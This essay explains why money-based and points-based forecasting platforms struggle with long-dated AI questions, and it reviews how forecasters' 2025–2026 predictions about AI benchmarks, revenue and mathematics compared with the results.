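Betting with money works poorly for forecasting distant events, even though it should make traders careful. Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 40% chance of happening within four years, and she can earn 4% a year on a safe deposit. A dollar in four years is worth about 85 cents to her now, so she will pay at most 34 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens. She will pay at most 51 cents for the opposite contract, which she thinks has a 60% chance of paying out. If the price of the first contract is between 34 and 49 cents, she has no reason to buy either one, so her trading won't move the price towards 40 cents.

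Kalshi has paid interest on open positions, which removes much of this effect. But a good forecaster can earn more than that interest elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that FutureSearch, a forecasting firm that contributed to the *AI 2027* forecasts, gained 6% on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio in about three months. A trader who expected to keep earning at that rate would want about 2.5 times her money back after four years, so she would pay only 16 cents for the contract. Because the best forecasters can earn such returns on other trades, they have the least reason to correct a long-dated price, even though they are the most able to. A trader who expects AGI to upend the economy may also doubt that her winnings will be worth much.

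Metaculus forecasters earn points and reputation, and they may wait even longer for them. The question on weakly general AI closes on 1 January 2200 and settles earlier only if such a system arrives, so a forecaster who said "not before 2100" can't be proved right in her lifetime.

### The record so far

The same forecasters also answer shorter-term questions that can already be checked, and most of their forecasts about AI have underestimated the pace of progress. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest 80% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

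The experts' answer implies that horizons double about every 216 days, which is close to METR's average since 2019. A doubling time of 131 days, METR's estimate for models since 2023, would have given a forecast of almost six hours by December. The panel seems to have continued the old trend after horizons had begun doubling faster. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

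*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from several groups with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the two had passed $100 billion by July. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem in about 2054. OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't yet confirmed it.

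These misses aren't independent, since one unexpectedly fast year affects benchmarks, revenue and mathematics together. Todd was also a forecaster during the period he is grading, although he includes his own failures. Most forecasters, however, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The institute's definition of AGI requires AI to do people's jobs, so predicting benchmark results too late doesn't prove that a panel's AGI forecast is equally late.

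This assessment is possible only because the forecasts were public and dated. Anyone can look up what Metaculus showed on 31 August 2025, whereas a commentator who said "soon" in 2023 can repeat it today without being proved wrong. According to 80,000 Hours, combining many forecasts also has a good record on near-term politics and economics. But forecasts tend to become less reliable the further ahead they look. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. October's median for weakly general AI was 312 days away, just beyond that range. The median for general AI was four years away, and the institute's 2050 date is more than 20 years away.

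AI forecasters may soon take over some of this work. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on current events, for the first time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* welcomes such systems partly because human platforms cover few topics and are prone to disputes over resolution criteria. An AI could very cheaply forecast AGI under ten definitions, which would show how much of the disagreement is about definitions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Success on questions that settle within a season is also weak evidence that an AI can predict dates years away.

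Metaculus also has AI questions that will settle soon. One is about the highest score on ARC-AGI-2 before 2027. In October the median of 755 forecasters was 96.5%, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 94.4% to 98.3%. By January anyone will be able to check that forecast, and a dashboard could show the result beside Metaculus's forecast date for AGI.
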